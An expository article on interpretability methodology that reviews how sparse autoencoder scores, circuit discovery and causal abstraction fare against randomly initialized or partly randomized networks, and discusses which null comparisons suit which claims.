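Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third kept the trained embeddings but randomized everything else. As a further control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent embedding.

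They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after seeing text that activated it. It then received passages with some words marked and used the description to judge which marks were correct. The scores for trained and random models largely overlapped, while the noise control scored far lower.

Many features of the random models respond to a single token, such as one that responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Even random embeddings give each token its own fixed vector, and a feature can detect that vector after it has passed through random layers. More generally, if an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make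 activations sparser than their input, but did not determine which effect matters more.

Measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary separated trained models from random ones. The entropy of this spread, which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token, rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed lower in random ones. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

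An early version of the paper suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version draws a conclusion only about the scores, which is all the experiment supports, and says that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### Measures that do separate them

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. Scores for automated descriptions were again close, though slightly higher for the trained model. But the trained model's features did much better at identifying known concepts and at removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.

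Some of this gap comes from the models and not the autoencoders. A probe applied directly to the activations reached 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The random model did better on another measure, which removes features and records how selectively this damages probes for different concepts. *SAEBench* cautions that its measures were meant to compare autoencoders on the same model.

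*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the matrix of derivatives that connects the features entering a computation with those leaving it. This matrix was always substantially sparser in trained models than in randomized ones, so each output feature in a trained model depended on fewer input features. The matrix describes what the model does with the features, which descriptions of the text that activates them leave out.

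*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

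| Measure, on Gemma-2-2B | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These differences are small, but the third version is a poor substitute for a random autoencoder. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. Each of the other versions fixed some parts and trained the rest. The results show that the scores hardly depend on learning the whole autoencoder, but not that a random one would score as well.

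Their test on artificial data is more direct because they knew the correct features. They represented 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words. But reappearing doesn't show that the language model learned a feature, since a detector for one token could also reappear reliably in autoencoders trained on a random model.

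### Algorithms found in random networks

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the activation components that represent one variable between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also found that randomly initialized language models matched an algorithm for indirect object identification, the task of choosing between John and Mary, in 100% of the swaps.

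The fault resembles that of a probe with too much capacity. If every input produces different activations, a complicated map can identify the input and do the computation itself. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this, but the method may then miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough to produce a match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed may be more informative than the match itself.

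*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, accounts for where in the model that behaviour happens, and contains no unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand met these criteria, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

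Even if a circuit beats a random network, it may not be the only explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and more than one algorithm got a perfect score on the swapping test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces the output. A more demanding test sets A to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every such test.

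### Which null is right?

Each kind of randomization can rule out a different alternative.

| What the researcher randomizes | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The architecture and the input produce the result without training |
| The layers above trained embeddings | The embeddings already contain the information |
| The labels used to train the model | Memorising arbitrary labels produces the same result |
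| The labels used to train the probe | The probe can learn almost anything from these activations |
| The autoencoder's weights | The result doesn't depend on what the autoencoder learned |

A result may still be true even if it is no better than a fully random network's. Parts of speech can be partly predicted from a random BERT's activations, because the activations reveal which word is present and many words have only one part of speech. Failing the comparison shows only that the result need not come from training the network.

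Training can also produce structure unrelated to the task in question. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, therefore includes both untrained networks and networks trained on other equations in its null. A result counts if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null. With 20 null networks, a result can pass by exceeding 19 of them, although the formula above then gives p = 2/21, or about 0.095.

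A randomization test can also be too easy to pass. In *PhysSAE*, every concept easily passed a test that shuffled its values across points in space and time. Networks of this kind compute smooth functions, and the shuffling destroys a concept's smoothness.

Other nulls are almost impossible to beat. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared directions that supposedly represent moral concepts with random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations. In a Qwen model, a few dimensions dominated the activations, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. On one measure with a maximum of 1, the null's 95th percentile was 0.995, so even a real effect could barely exceed it.

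*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test whether a direction carries a particular cue. Random directions with matching covariance show how a typical direction affects the model's output. Directions fitted to shuffled labels show what the fitting procedure produces without information about the cue.

Stricter nulls can remove a large share of findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. About 40 gave at least weakly positive results, roughly 27 of those survived a first null, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one.
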